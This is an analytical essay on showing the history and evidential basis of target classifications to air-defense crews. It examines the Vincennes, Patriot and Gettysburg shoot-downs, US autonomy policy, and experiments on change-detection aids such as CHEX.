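Even for a single cell, the value is less straightforward than the definition suggests, because it comes from a curve showing how often the detector finds a drone that is there. The probability that a drone is there when the detector reports one differs because it also depends on how common false detections are. In the three-drone tests, about 19 percent of detections were false.

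Some of the study's other labels provide useful provenance and are easy to add. When the software fills a gap in a track with a predicted position, it marks the position as predicted. A receiver that ignored the mark would count old evidence again as a new detection. The adapter also labels an altitude as measured when it comes from the sensor, because an earlier version of the system assumed an altitude.

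The results also show why the record needs the sensor's own times. The simulation ran about 17 times slower than the scene it represented, so detections that should have been 0.64 seconds apart arrived 10.9 seconds apart, and tracks expired before the next detection came. Scored by the computer's clock, the software had an accurate track 14.6 percent of the time, with about 70 breaks per run. Replaying the same detections with the sensor's timing raised the accurate share to 41.5 percent and reduced the breaks to about four per run.

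All of these results came from simulation, without real radios, and the ten main runs used the same flight paths with different random noise, so the 73.7 percent figure applies only to that scene. But any tracker can make the underlying mistake of assigning one drone's detection to another when the two are close.

### What a full record costs

A system that follows 300 objects and stores ten 200-byte reports a second for each would produce about 52 gigabytes a day, filling a four-terabyte disk in about 11 weeks. Adding a 20-kilobyte picture to every report would raise the total to about 5 terabytes a day. Designers could keep only the pictures from around the time of a label change, a conflict or an override, but this risks discarding pictures that would have revealed an unnoticed error.

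Bandwidth is usually the tighter limit. Even without pictures, those reports need 4.8 megabits a second, which is little for a cable but a lot for many military radio links. Marshall and colleagues report that SAPIENT's move from a text format to a binary one was expected to reduce message size by about 60 percent, which they call critical for many defense uses. Arévalo Nogales suggests compressing sensor data and sending some values only when they change enough, though this loses some detail. This loss may be acceptable for a position, but an identifier must arrive intact to match the original report.

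A practical compromise is to send identifiers with the label and keep the full record near the sensor, so the crew can request details for the few tracks that need them. SAPIENT already allows this for pictures, which a report can reference by web address. But the connection may fail or be too slow when the crew has to decide.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because a source's name can reveal that a secret sensor exists, and the time and place of its reports can reveal its range. Replacing the name with a random code helps, but an opponent who obtains enough messages under the same code may still work out where the sensor is. Using a new code for every report is safer. The receiver can still recognize a relayed copy of a report, provided that each relay keeps the original code, but can no longer tell when two different reports came from the same sensor and may share its faults.

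### What US policy requires of the interface

US policy on autonomous weapons used to include a requirement close to provenance. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required the interface of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "provide traceable feedback on system status." The 2023 revision, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, replaced "traceable" with "transparent". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described the directive as the policy in force in May 2025.

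The revised clause requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example because it clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must also give feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A separate clause, new in 2023, requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain a system's technology and the sources of its data. Scharre (2023), who annotated the changes, links this wording to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

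The "system status" clause doesn't mention the sources of a target's label or its earlier values, though the term could reasonably include a failed sensor. The wording on data sources comes closer to covering these, since auditing a classification is difficult without a record of the evidence. But "relevant personnel" could be investigators or engineers, so a manufacturer could arguably satisfy that clause with a log the operator never sees during an engagement.

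## Three shoot-downs and what the displays did not show

The case for showing crews a track's history draws heavily on incidents in which air-defense crews fired on the wrong aircraft. Stated as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The identification of the aircraft, or the evidence behind it, changed before the crew fired.
2. The display showed only the latest state.
3. A crew that saw the history would have judged better in the time it had.

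Recordings and testimony can show whether an identification changed and what was on the screen. But the recommendation depends on whether the crew would have done better with a different screen, which is much harder to establish. A missing history would not have mattered if, for example, nobody looked at the display or the current reading was already enough to prevent the mistake.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

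On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both civil and military traffic. When the plane took off, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes from detection to impact. It used testimony and recordings from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, displays and weapons. Times in the table are in UTC and distances are in nautical miles.

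| Time | What the system held | What the screens showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, with a transponder code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | "Unknown-assumed enemy" | Possibly a fighter |
| 06:50 | Aircraft at 34 miles and 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | A military reply on a separate IFF set; an "F-14" tag on a large screen | An Iranian F-14 |
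| 06:52 | Aircraft at 20 miles and 10,000 feet, climbing | Current altitude on the consoles, none on the large screens | An F-14, which some operators later recalled as descending |
| 06:53 | Aircraft at 16 miles and 11,230 feet, climbing | The same | An F-14, soon reported as diving |
| 06:54 | Aircraft at 10 miles and 12,950 feet when the first missile left | The same | An F-14 attacking the ship |

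The identification as an F-14 was based on one stray IFF reply. The operator who supervised identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF set accepted replies only from a chosen area, which stayed over the airfield as the airliner flew on unless he moved it by hand. The atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield could have answered the query.

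The set showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to all stations. Aegis never attached the reply to the airliner's track, and another operator who repeated the query got only Mode III, so the identification depended on a single reply that nobody could reproduce. The Mode III reply did not prove the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed civil air routes.

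The tag "F-14", which an operator had attached to the symbol on a large screen, showed none of this. The tag could hold 24 characters, enough for "F-14? ONE MODE II REPLY", so the display could have shown at least a hint of the basis for the identification if the crew had been in the habit of typing it in.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 label changed the outcome. In his endorsement of the investigation, he argued that without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. This is a serious objection to the value of any label history, because every entry in this one would have indicated a threat. But Crowe may have understated the effect of a definite label. At 06:51 an officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and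 the captain raised his hand in acknowledgment. He might have asked for more information if the large screen had still read "unknown".

### A climbing airliner reported as diving

The airliner climbed throughout its flight. Between 06:48 and the start of 06:54, its recorded altitude rose from 2,500 to 12,370 feet, an average of about 1,600 feet a minute. But when the airliner was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data to the senior officers, began reporting that its altitude was falling. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after his first such report.

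Fogarty's team attributed the false reports partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously fits the data to that expectation. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation also raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out range and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he confused the two himself. Such a mix-up is easy to imagine because in the last minute the aircraft was 16 to 10 miles away and 11,000 to 13,000 feet up, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have been miles or thousands of feet.

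General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, blamed the captain's air-warfare adviser for not checking the console in front of him. He wrote that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. But the readout gave only the current altitude, so one look couldn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. The adviser would have had to look twice, or remember an earlier reading, while the ship's guns were firing and his colleagues were shouting.

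The strongest evidence in this case for displaying history concerns altitude, not the label. A small graph of altitude over the previous two minutes would have shown a rise of more than 2,000 feet at a glance. Even an upward arrow would have contradicted the reports. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the Navy to look at marking contacts there as ascending or descending.

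It is unclear whether a correct altitude would have stopped the captain from firing. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone led him to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered the ship's warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. That finding supports the case for a better display, but it also means that the latest data were correct and the crew acted on spoken reports instead.

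### The reused track number

A second aircraft may account for some reports of a descent. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes the explanation that the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, gave in interviews. US and British ships in the area shared tracks over a radio network called Link 11, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, which was outside its own block.

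Aegis matched the two tracks and adopted 4131 automatically, without alerting the operators. This freed the number 4474, which the destroyer Spruance, outside the Persian Gulf, happened to give to a US Navy A-6 attack jet. A British ship then passed the A-6's track into the network the Vincennes was using. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and got the data for the A-6, which was fast and descending.

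The software kept following each aircraft correctly, unlike in a track swap. Aegis had an internal number for the airliner that stayed the same from detection to impact, but the operators couldn't see it. They referred to the aircraft by a different number, which changed.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical branch, presents the exchange as fact and describes the answer as correct but about the wrong aircraft. But the captain's question does not appear in the official timeline. Dotterway's source for it is Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew.

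The recordings support part of his account. They show that at 06:52 one console selected 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is the most telling detail, because two operators later recalled the supposed F-14 at 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's own report gave 445. The airliner's recorded speed peaked at 385 knots before the missiles hit. Stress alone poorly explains why several people recalled nearly the same wrong speed, unless they had heard it from one another.

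Dotterway also calculated the correlation between altitude and range in the recorded data. It was −0.293 with the reading for 4474 included and −0.997 without it. This confirms that the reading came from another aircraft, which its distance and direction had already made clear. The calculation can't show who in the crew relied on the reading.

Other details do not fit the explanation well. At 06:52 the airliner was between about 8,400 and 10,000 feet. An operator who looked at its altitude and then at the A-6's would have seen the figure go up. Even a jet descending at 4,000 feet a minute loses only about 330 feet in five seconds. And 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, by about 06:53:45, just as the coordinator began to report a descent.

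The timing isn't conclusive, because some times in the official reconstruction are estimates. Investigators also could not recover what the captain and two of his senior officers had selected on their consoles. The reused number probably added a misleading reading at a bad moment, but it doesn't easily explain the coordinator's reports in the last half-minute.

The official investigation concluded that no track crossover had occurred on Link 11. That finding covers only whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131, not the reuse of 4474. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, Roberts (1992) contends that the official report never fully included the evidence on swapped numbers, although Rogers said that the investigators had heard it. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, also objects that the stress explanation began as the investigators' conjecture and came to be treated as a finding.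 Psychologists who had read the report told Congress that failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed, and Congress then funded research on the subject.

In a passage Roberts quotes from Rogers's book, the Navy medical team that had visited the ship considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people at their own displays would all misperceive the same data. This would be a strong point if they had reached their conclusions separately, but Crowe noted that it was not clear they had. They could hear one another on a shared voice circuit, so one person's error could have shaped what several of them remembered.

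*The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, treats the swapped numbers as a possible factor and leaves open how much they contributed. That seems right. It is also consistent with the official finding that Aegis worked as designed, because the design allowed a number to pass from one aircraft to another without an alert.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* raises a more damaging objection. Before 4474 reappeared, Rogers had already announced that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, so the A-6 can't have prompted his original intention to fire. But he held his fire for more than a minute after the aircraft passed the 20-mile point, and misleading reports during that time could still have affected his final decision.

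If the number did mislead the crew, a history display was one of several possible remedies. The full readout for 4474 would have included a distance of 110 miles, and anyone who read that far could have seen the mistake. The words "was 4474" beside the airliner's new number would have been quicker to notice. A rule against reusing a number for several minutes would have prevented the confusion without adding anything to the screen.

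### The same track on the frigate Sides

The nearest thing to a comparison is the Sides, which received much the same track data as the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he judged it no threat because it was slow and climbing, it had no detectable radar emissions, and F-14s had no record of attacking ships. Two of his crew told Fogarty's team that they had identified it as a regular airliner at about 06:51 and had told an officer, but the officer did not recall hearing this.

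Carlson reached this judgment without a history display, so at least one crew could make it from the existing data. But his ship was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying toward it. He also did not share his assessment, because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had information he lacked. A better display on the Vincennes would not have removed that assumption, and a radio call from the Sides might have helped more.

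Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats. His large screen was set to show the surface battle. He could have taken in an altitude arrow on it, but he probably would not have had time to read a list of past labels.

### The Patriot battery, 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004.

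The Patriot computer was tracking an object whose flight path matched its stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed the symbol for such a missile, heading directly for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, believed they were under attack and fired in self-defense.

The published summary records no classification before the missile label. On that evidence, the label was wrong from the start, and a classification history would have contained one entry. A crew that consulted the history would have seen no changes or conflicting labels, which might have made them more confident in the missile label.

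The inquiry did find that the label would probably have changed if the crew had waited to fire, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change. Before the launch, showing the label's age might have helped somewhat. "Anti-radiation missile, first classified 20 seconds ago" would at least have shown that the computer had based the classification on a short stretch of flight.

Showing the basis for the label would have been even more useful. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry found them much broader than the threat from Iraq required. An accurate display would have read something like "flight path fits broad missile criteria; no IFF reply; no other source". The missing reply was also weak evidence. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, perhaps without its crew knowing. The battery's encrypted query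 worked, but the battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that could have served as a check.

It is doubtful that the crew would have acted on such a line. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on general threats and gave them little practice in recognizing false alarms. They were also cut off from the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The inquiry also criticized the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

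The computer's criteria also gave too little weight to how rare real targets were. In its 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war's first 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. At that ratio, most missile labels could be false even if the computer seldom erred. A calibrated probability might reveal this problem, but a display of the label's history would not.

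### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on December 21, 2024, UTC, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

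The strike group had been defending itself that night against Houthi forces in Yemen. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that it had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air. The public accounts give this sequence:

| Stage | What the system held | What the screen showed | What the crew believed |
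|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening | Recurring IFF faults; Link 16 back after about three hours out | IFF data sometimes stale or missing | IFF and Link 16 were working, and all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Jets return to the carrier | Several pieces of evidence that the jets were friendly | "Unknown" | The contacts were not friendly |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The same jets, approaching to land | Contacts identified as hostile missiles | Cruise missiles were attacking the strike group |

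TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF problems. Some replies on the screen were out of date, some encrypted replies did not appear, and some failed to match tracks from other ships. The watchstanders did not know the system was faulty.

The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that the incoming operators had not learned of the IFF fault. Air Force Times and TWZ do not mention the handover, so it is less well established than the crew's ignorance of the fault, which TWZ also reports. If the handover happened, it shows a practical benefit of recorded provenance, because a fault mark on the display would still be there for the next watch even if the outgoing operators did not pass on what they knew.

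The fault made a missing reply weaker evidence that the object was a missile. In an invented example, a working IFF system gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault makes the system miss half of the friendly replies, a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. The symbol looks the same in both cases, but the label "No reply, IFF degraded" would have shown the operators which case applied.

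A record of the jets' movements might also have helped. The jet that the Gettysburg shot down was a tanker that had refueled the second jet a short while earlier. An hour of such flying looks nothing like a cruise missile's path from Yemen. But the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. The ship's record of the jets may therefore have had a gap, or have begun only minutes before it fired.

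The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed was a different and perhaps more basic kind of error. A crew that believes this will read almost any contact as hostile. A count of aircraft launched and recovered would correct the belief directly, while a history of each track's labels would correct it only if the crew looked up the right track and asked why it had ever been labeled friendly.

At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting. In this case somebody did see a changed identification on a display, but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain then gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

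The investigation judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, according to TWZ. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Equipment also mattered, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

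### How the premises fare

| Case | Identification or its basis changed before firing | Display showed only the latest state | History would have helped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Yes, from "unknown-assumed enemy" to "F-14"; the track number changed too | Largely true, but the latest data were correct | Plausible for altitude and the old number, doubtful for the label |
| Patriot | No change on record | Probably, but there was no earlier label to show | No, though the label's basis might have |
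| Gettysburg | Yes, from "unknown" to cruise missile | Not established | Possible, but the IFF fault mattered more |

The classification changed on the two ships but not at the Patriot battery. On the Vincennes, "unknown-assumed enemy" was already a step toward firing, and on the Gettysburg, "unknown" was already wrong. On the published evidence, a record of the changes would not have shown either crew an earlier, settled classification of "friend" or "airliner".

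The premise about the display is well supported only for the Vincennes, where investigators described the screens in detail. Even there, the evidence is limited because the consoles held enough current information to identify the mistake. The crew's problem was getting the right figure for the right aircraft to the person making the decision.

None of the cases shows that a history would have led to a better judgment. The most promising thing to display is the altitude trend on the Vincennes, because the crew could have read it in a second and it would have contradicted a specific false report. There is much weaker support for showing past labels. Across all three cases, the best support is for showing the basis of the identification, which was a stray IFF reply on the Vincennes, broad missile criteria at the Patriot battery and a faulty IFF system on the Gettysburg. All three crews treated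 weak evidence as strong, and the symbols on their displays did not show that it was weak.

Explanations other than the displays are at least as strong. On the Vincennes, the gun battle distracted the captain, a jammed gun forced a violent turn that threw loose equipment around the room, and the crew had moved much of the responsibility for air defense away from its usual position. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that Rogers had created some of the time pressure himself by heading toward the boats at high speed. The Patriot crew's rules allowed firing on an uncorroborated label, and their training encouraged it. On the Gettysburg, better reporting of faults and more practice with the carrier could have prevented the mistake without any change to the screens.

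Another problem is that investigators study the occasions when a crew fired, not the far more numerous ones when an identification changed and nothing happened. In the month before the Vincennes shoot-down, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to other craft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones. If labels often changed on those tracks too, a change before firing is weak evidence that the change, or the crew's failure to see it, caused the error. The friendly-fire losses near Iran in 2026 can't support either side of the argument without an investigator's account of what the crews' displays showed.

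## Change logs, alerts and replays for noticing a changed classification

Experimenters can give people different displays of the same simulated aircraft and count the changes each group misses, which investigators can't do after a real shoot-down. Several teams have tested logs of recent changes this way. The logs worked very well when people only had to look for changes, but badly when they also had to defend a ship.

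### Why people miss changes on a screen

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change on a display. People normally notice a change because something flashes or jumps. Anyone who blinks, looks at another screen or closes a window at that moment misses this cue, and can then find the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of how it looked before.

A display that shows only the present state leaves the operator to compare current classifications with earlier ones. St. John and Smallman (2006) argue in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that memory is a poor basis for this comparison, because people store few details of a scene beyond those they need at the time. The symbols also move, so an operator who returns after two minutes has to work out which symbol was near the coast before checking whether its label has changed.

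People can miss a changed classification even on a nearly empty map. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, tested 18 students on a command display that the US Army was already using. The map held at most the student's own symbol and one other. The students caught every appearance and disappearance and most changes of color, which showed whose side the unit was on. But they missed about a quarter of the changes to the icon that showed the type of unit. They caught only 53 percent of changes between a wheeled vehicle and a Bradley infantry carrier, whose icons look alike, but more than 85 percent of those involving the simpler reconnaissance icon.

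The students also had side tasks, such as sending a message, that opened windows over parts of the map. They caught only about half of the changes that happened during a side task or just as its last window closed.

These students had only a short tutorial and 24 practice trials, so an experienced crew might do better. But unlike most later experiments, the study directly tested changes to the class icon. It suggests that an operator is more likely to miss a small icon changing from "drone" to "bird" than a frame turning from yellow to red.

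### Four ways to show what changed

A change log is a plain chronological table beside the map. Software detects each change and adds a row with the time, the aircraft's number and what changed. The operator then has to find that aircraft on the map, which is slow when the map shows dozens.

With alert circles, the software marks changes on the map itself by drawing a red circle around each aircraft that has changed. All the circles look the same, so they don't show what changed or which change matters most. They also add clutter to a crowded map.

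With fast replay, the operator presses a button and the map jumps back to the start of the last interruption. It then plays forward at 20 times normal speed until it catches up with the present, so a two-minute interruption takes about six seconds to replay. The operator still has to spot the changes unaided and can't watch the live picture during the replay. A marked version adds a small red triangle and a "pop" sound as each change occurs.

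CHEX (Change History EXplicit) is a sortable table linked to the map. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other rows in the table, and selecting an aircraft on the map highlights its rows. If a CHEX table held class labels, an operator could select "14:05, track 212, bird to drone" and see where the object was and whether its label had changed before.

The design keeps notices off the map until the operator asks for them. St. John and Smallman present this as a compromise between putting notices on the map, where they are easy to find but hide other things, and listing them in a side table, which hides nothing but requires the operator to look away from the map.

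### The original CHEX experiments

The team that developed CHEX ran the first two experiments on it. Smallman and St. John review both in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*.

In the first, undergraduates monitored a simulated airspace around a warship, with either 13 or 40 aircraft on the screen. They had to find and identify the most threatening changes, such as a new course or a new electronic emission, as quickly as possible, both while watching the screen and after a minute of mental arithmetic. One group saw only the present state, on a display comparable to those in the Navy's combat information centers. The other groups had a plain table, a plain table with alert circles, or CHEX.

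Users of the present-state display correctly identified only 34 percent of critical changes. Users of the plain table did better, and adding alert circles to it did not help further. With 40 aircraft on the screen, CHEX users identified changes 80 percent faster than users of the present-state display and 40 percent faster than users of the alert circles. Heavier traffic made little difference to CHEX users.

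The students also rated their confidence before and after trying the task. It fell by 26 percent among those with the present-state display and rose among CHEX users. So operators who say they would notice a changed label without help may well be wrong.

The review doesn't give the number of participants. The comparison with the plain table can't show why CHEX did better, because CHEX added both sorting and the link to the map.

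St. John, Smallman and Manes added replay in the second experiment of *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. They recruited 35 people through online advertisements, local universities and their own company, and assigned each to one of five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes per scenario. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. To report a change, the participant selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed.

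| Display | Changes caught | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state only | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Plain replay | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Marked replay | About 80% | Not given | Not given |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Plain replay was worse than no aid, because it took time and didn't make the changes easier to see. People liked it anyway and pressed the button more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions. They used it as much in the last scenario as in the first. Operators' enthusiasm for a replay button is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

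The fifth display left the red triangles on the live map until the participant reported the change. Its users missed few changes, but they gave more wrong answers than any other group. They knew that an aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. A mark that shows only that a label is new would have the same weakness.

CHEX earned its perfect score under favorable conditions. The software detected every significant change without error and logged only the changes that participants had to report, so its table was in effect a list of the answers. It also played a sound for each new row and turned the row gray once the participant had reported it. The experiment shows that people can work through such a list quickly, but not that the list would help someone who also has to decide what to do about each aircraft.

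No class labels changed in this experiment. About half of the changes were aircraft crossing a range ring, which leaves a clue on the map because the aircraft is now just inside the ring. A quarter were new aircraft. A changed label leaves no clue once the new value replaces the old one, so people with a present-state display might catch fewer than 60 percent of label changes.

### CHEX in a busier task

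Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, rebuilt CHEX in a simulation of a Canadian frigate's air defense. In their first experiment, 51 students classified each aircraft as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile by counting how many of five cues, such as altitude, IFF status and country of origin, were threatening. At the same time, they had to judge how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship, fire missiles at it, and notice critical changes, in which an aircraft they had already classified became hostile.

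Each student played 16 four-minute scenarios, with no more than ten aircraft on the screen at once. Each scenario contained 33 changes, eight of them critical. A CHEX table beside the radar logged all 33 changes for 25 of the students, while the other 26 had no table.

Out of 128 critical changes per student, the CHEX group missed an average of about 19 (14.9 percent) and the other group about 17 (13.2 percent). That difference is small enough to be due to chance. CHEX didn't speed up detection either.

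However, CHEX users rated their mental load higher than the others did (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3) and let significantly more attackers hit the ship.

Eye tracking also showed that both groups looked at nearly nine in ten of the critical changes within 15 seconds, either on the radar or in the table. But CHEX users more often looked at a change without acting on it, even though they spent longer looking at these missed changes (about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds in the other group).

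In the second experiment, 39 students had no other jobs. They only had to press a button when an aircraft became hostile, and the software worked out the threat level for them. The table was the same. This time CHEX users missed far fewer changes than the group without it, detected them faster, and reported less mental load (6.0 against 7.2) and less time pressure.

Students without CHEX, oddly, missed many more changes when detection was their only job than when they had four, which makes the first experiment's findings less certain. Vallières and colleagues suggest that the four-job task undercounted misses, because any action on a changed aircraft within 15 seconds counted as noticing the change, even if the student had clicked on it for another reason. Such clicks could have hidden a real benefit of CHEX, but they can't explain the extra hits on the ship.

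### Why the results differ

Clutter is the most obvious possible explanation. St. John and colleagues logged only significant changes, about 2.4 a minute, and played a sound for each. Vallières and colleagues logged every change silently, about eight a minute, and three-quarters of them didn't matter. Some changes also took up several rows because the table listed each altered attribute separately.

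But clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the same cluttered table helped when detecting changes was the only job. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2012) reduced the information in the table in an earlier version of the busy task, reported in *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations*, and the table still didn't help. Filtering may be necessary, but that result gives little reason to think it is enough.

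Divided attention fits the evidence better. In the busy task, students looked at the table for 2.4 percent of the time, or about six seconds per scenario, and used it for 12.5 percent of their aircraft selections. When they only had to look for changes, those figures rose to 11.5 and 45.5 percent. The table helped with only one of the jobs in the busy task, while the radar and the list of cues helped with all of them. Students who rarely looked at the table could gain little from it, but they still had to keep deciding whether to look.

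The value of noticing a change also differed between the tasks. When detection was the only job, responding to a useful row took a single button press. In the busy task, the student still had to select the aircraft, check its five cues, reclassify it, judge how soon it would arrive and fire. If those later steps were what limited performance, noticing changes faster would not have saved the ship. An air-defense crew's work is much closer to the busy task.

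The 2016 experiments did not include interruptions, and helping people recover from them may be CHEX's main strength. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) tested this with the same simulation. Of the 62 students, 20 had a change table, 21 had no aid and the rest had a timeline. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered questions about the mission. Students with the table took about 2.6 seconds to resume work, compared with 2.1 seconds for those without an aid, and again reported a higher mental load. They looked at the table for only 5 percent of the 40 seconds after an interruption.

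The table might be more useful after an important change, which that test did not include. To isolate the effect of the interruption itself, the researchers arranged for no aircraft to become hostile during it or in the 20 seconds before and after, so the table had no critical changes to show returning students. Hodgetts and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which a simplified table improved students' awareness of the situation in this kind of task.

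### Alerts for critical changes only

An alert can signal the few changes that matter without making the operator read a list. *Pip and Pop* (Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues) tested this in the same frigate simulation with 32 students. In half the scenarios, five short tones sounded whenever an aircraft became hostile. The other changes, about three-quarters of the total, triggered no sound.

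With the tones, students caught 88 percent of critical changes instead of 81 percent, and took 3.9 seconds instead of 4.5. They also rated the mental demand lower and left fewer aircraft unclassified. This was the best result for any aid in the busy task. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of selecting the critical changes from the benefit of using sound, which leaves the eyes free.

The tones worked under favorable conditions, with no false alarms and no other sounds for the students to hear. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, worked amid gunfire, shouting and a busy voice circuit. The tone didn't indicate which aircraft had become hostile, but that aircraft also changed speed or direction on the radar at the same moment, which gave the students a second clue. A change of class label comes with no such movement, so the symbol itself would have to flash when the tone sounded.

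A more recent approach alerts people only to what they haven't looked at. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tracked the gaze of a mission commander protecting a simulated convoy with three drones. If a drone was lost or the convoy entered a threat area, and the commander hadn't looked at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, the system displayed a message, a color change or a blinking box. The participants were 25 students, mostly cadets and others with military training, and each did one trial with the alerts and one without.

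Scores were higher on average with the alerts, but only the students who had them in the second trial clearly improved. Those who had them first scored about the same both times. Practice probably explains the difference. If practice and the alerts each added five points, students who got the alerts second would gain ten points, while for those who got them first the two effects would cancel out. The higher average is therefore some evidence that the alerts helped, unless students learned more from practicing without the alerts than with them.

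This isn't strong evidence, because the alerts didn't significantly shorten the time to a first decision after an interruption, and 88 percent of the students reported not noticing them. Jei and colleagues suggest that unnoticed cues may still have influenced decisions, but acknowledge that this needs more study. The score was a weighted mix of the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported, and no one has validated it as a measure of human performance.

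The system also counts a change as noticed once the operator has looked at it. Students in the frigate simulation looked at many changes without noticing them, especially when they had CHEX. A gaze-based system would have withheld the alert in those cases. Waiting for the operator to select the track or acknowledge the change would be more reliable but would require an extra action.

### How many rows a classifier would produce

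Suppose a crew is following 20 tracks and each track's label changes twice a minute. A log of every change would gain

20 × 2 = 40 rows a minute,

or one every second and a half. That is about five times the rate in the busy frigate task and 17 times the rate at which CHEX users caught everything. An operator who gave the table 2.4 percent of the time, as the students did, would have about a second and a half each minute to read 40 rows. After a two-minute interruption, 80 new rows would be waiting.

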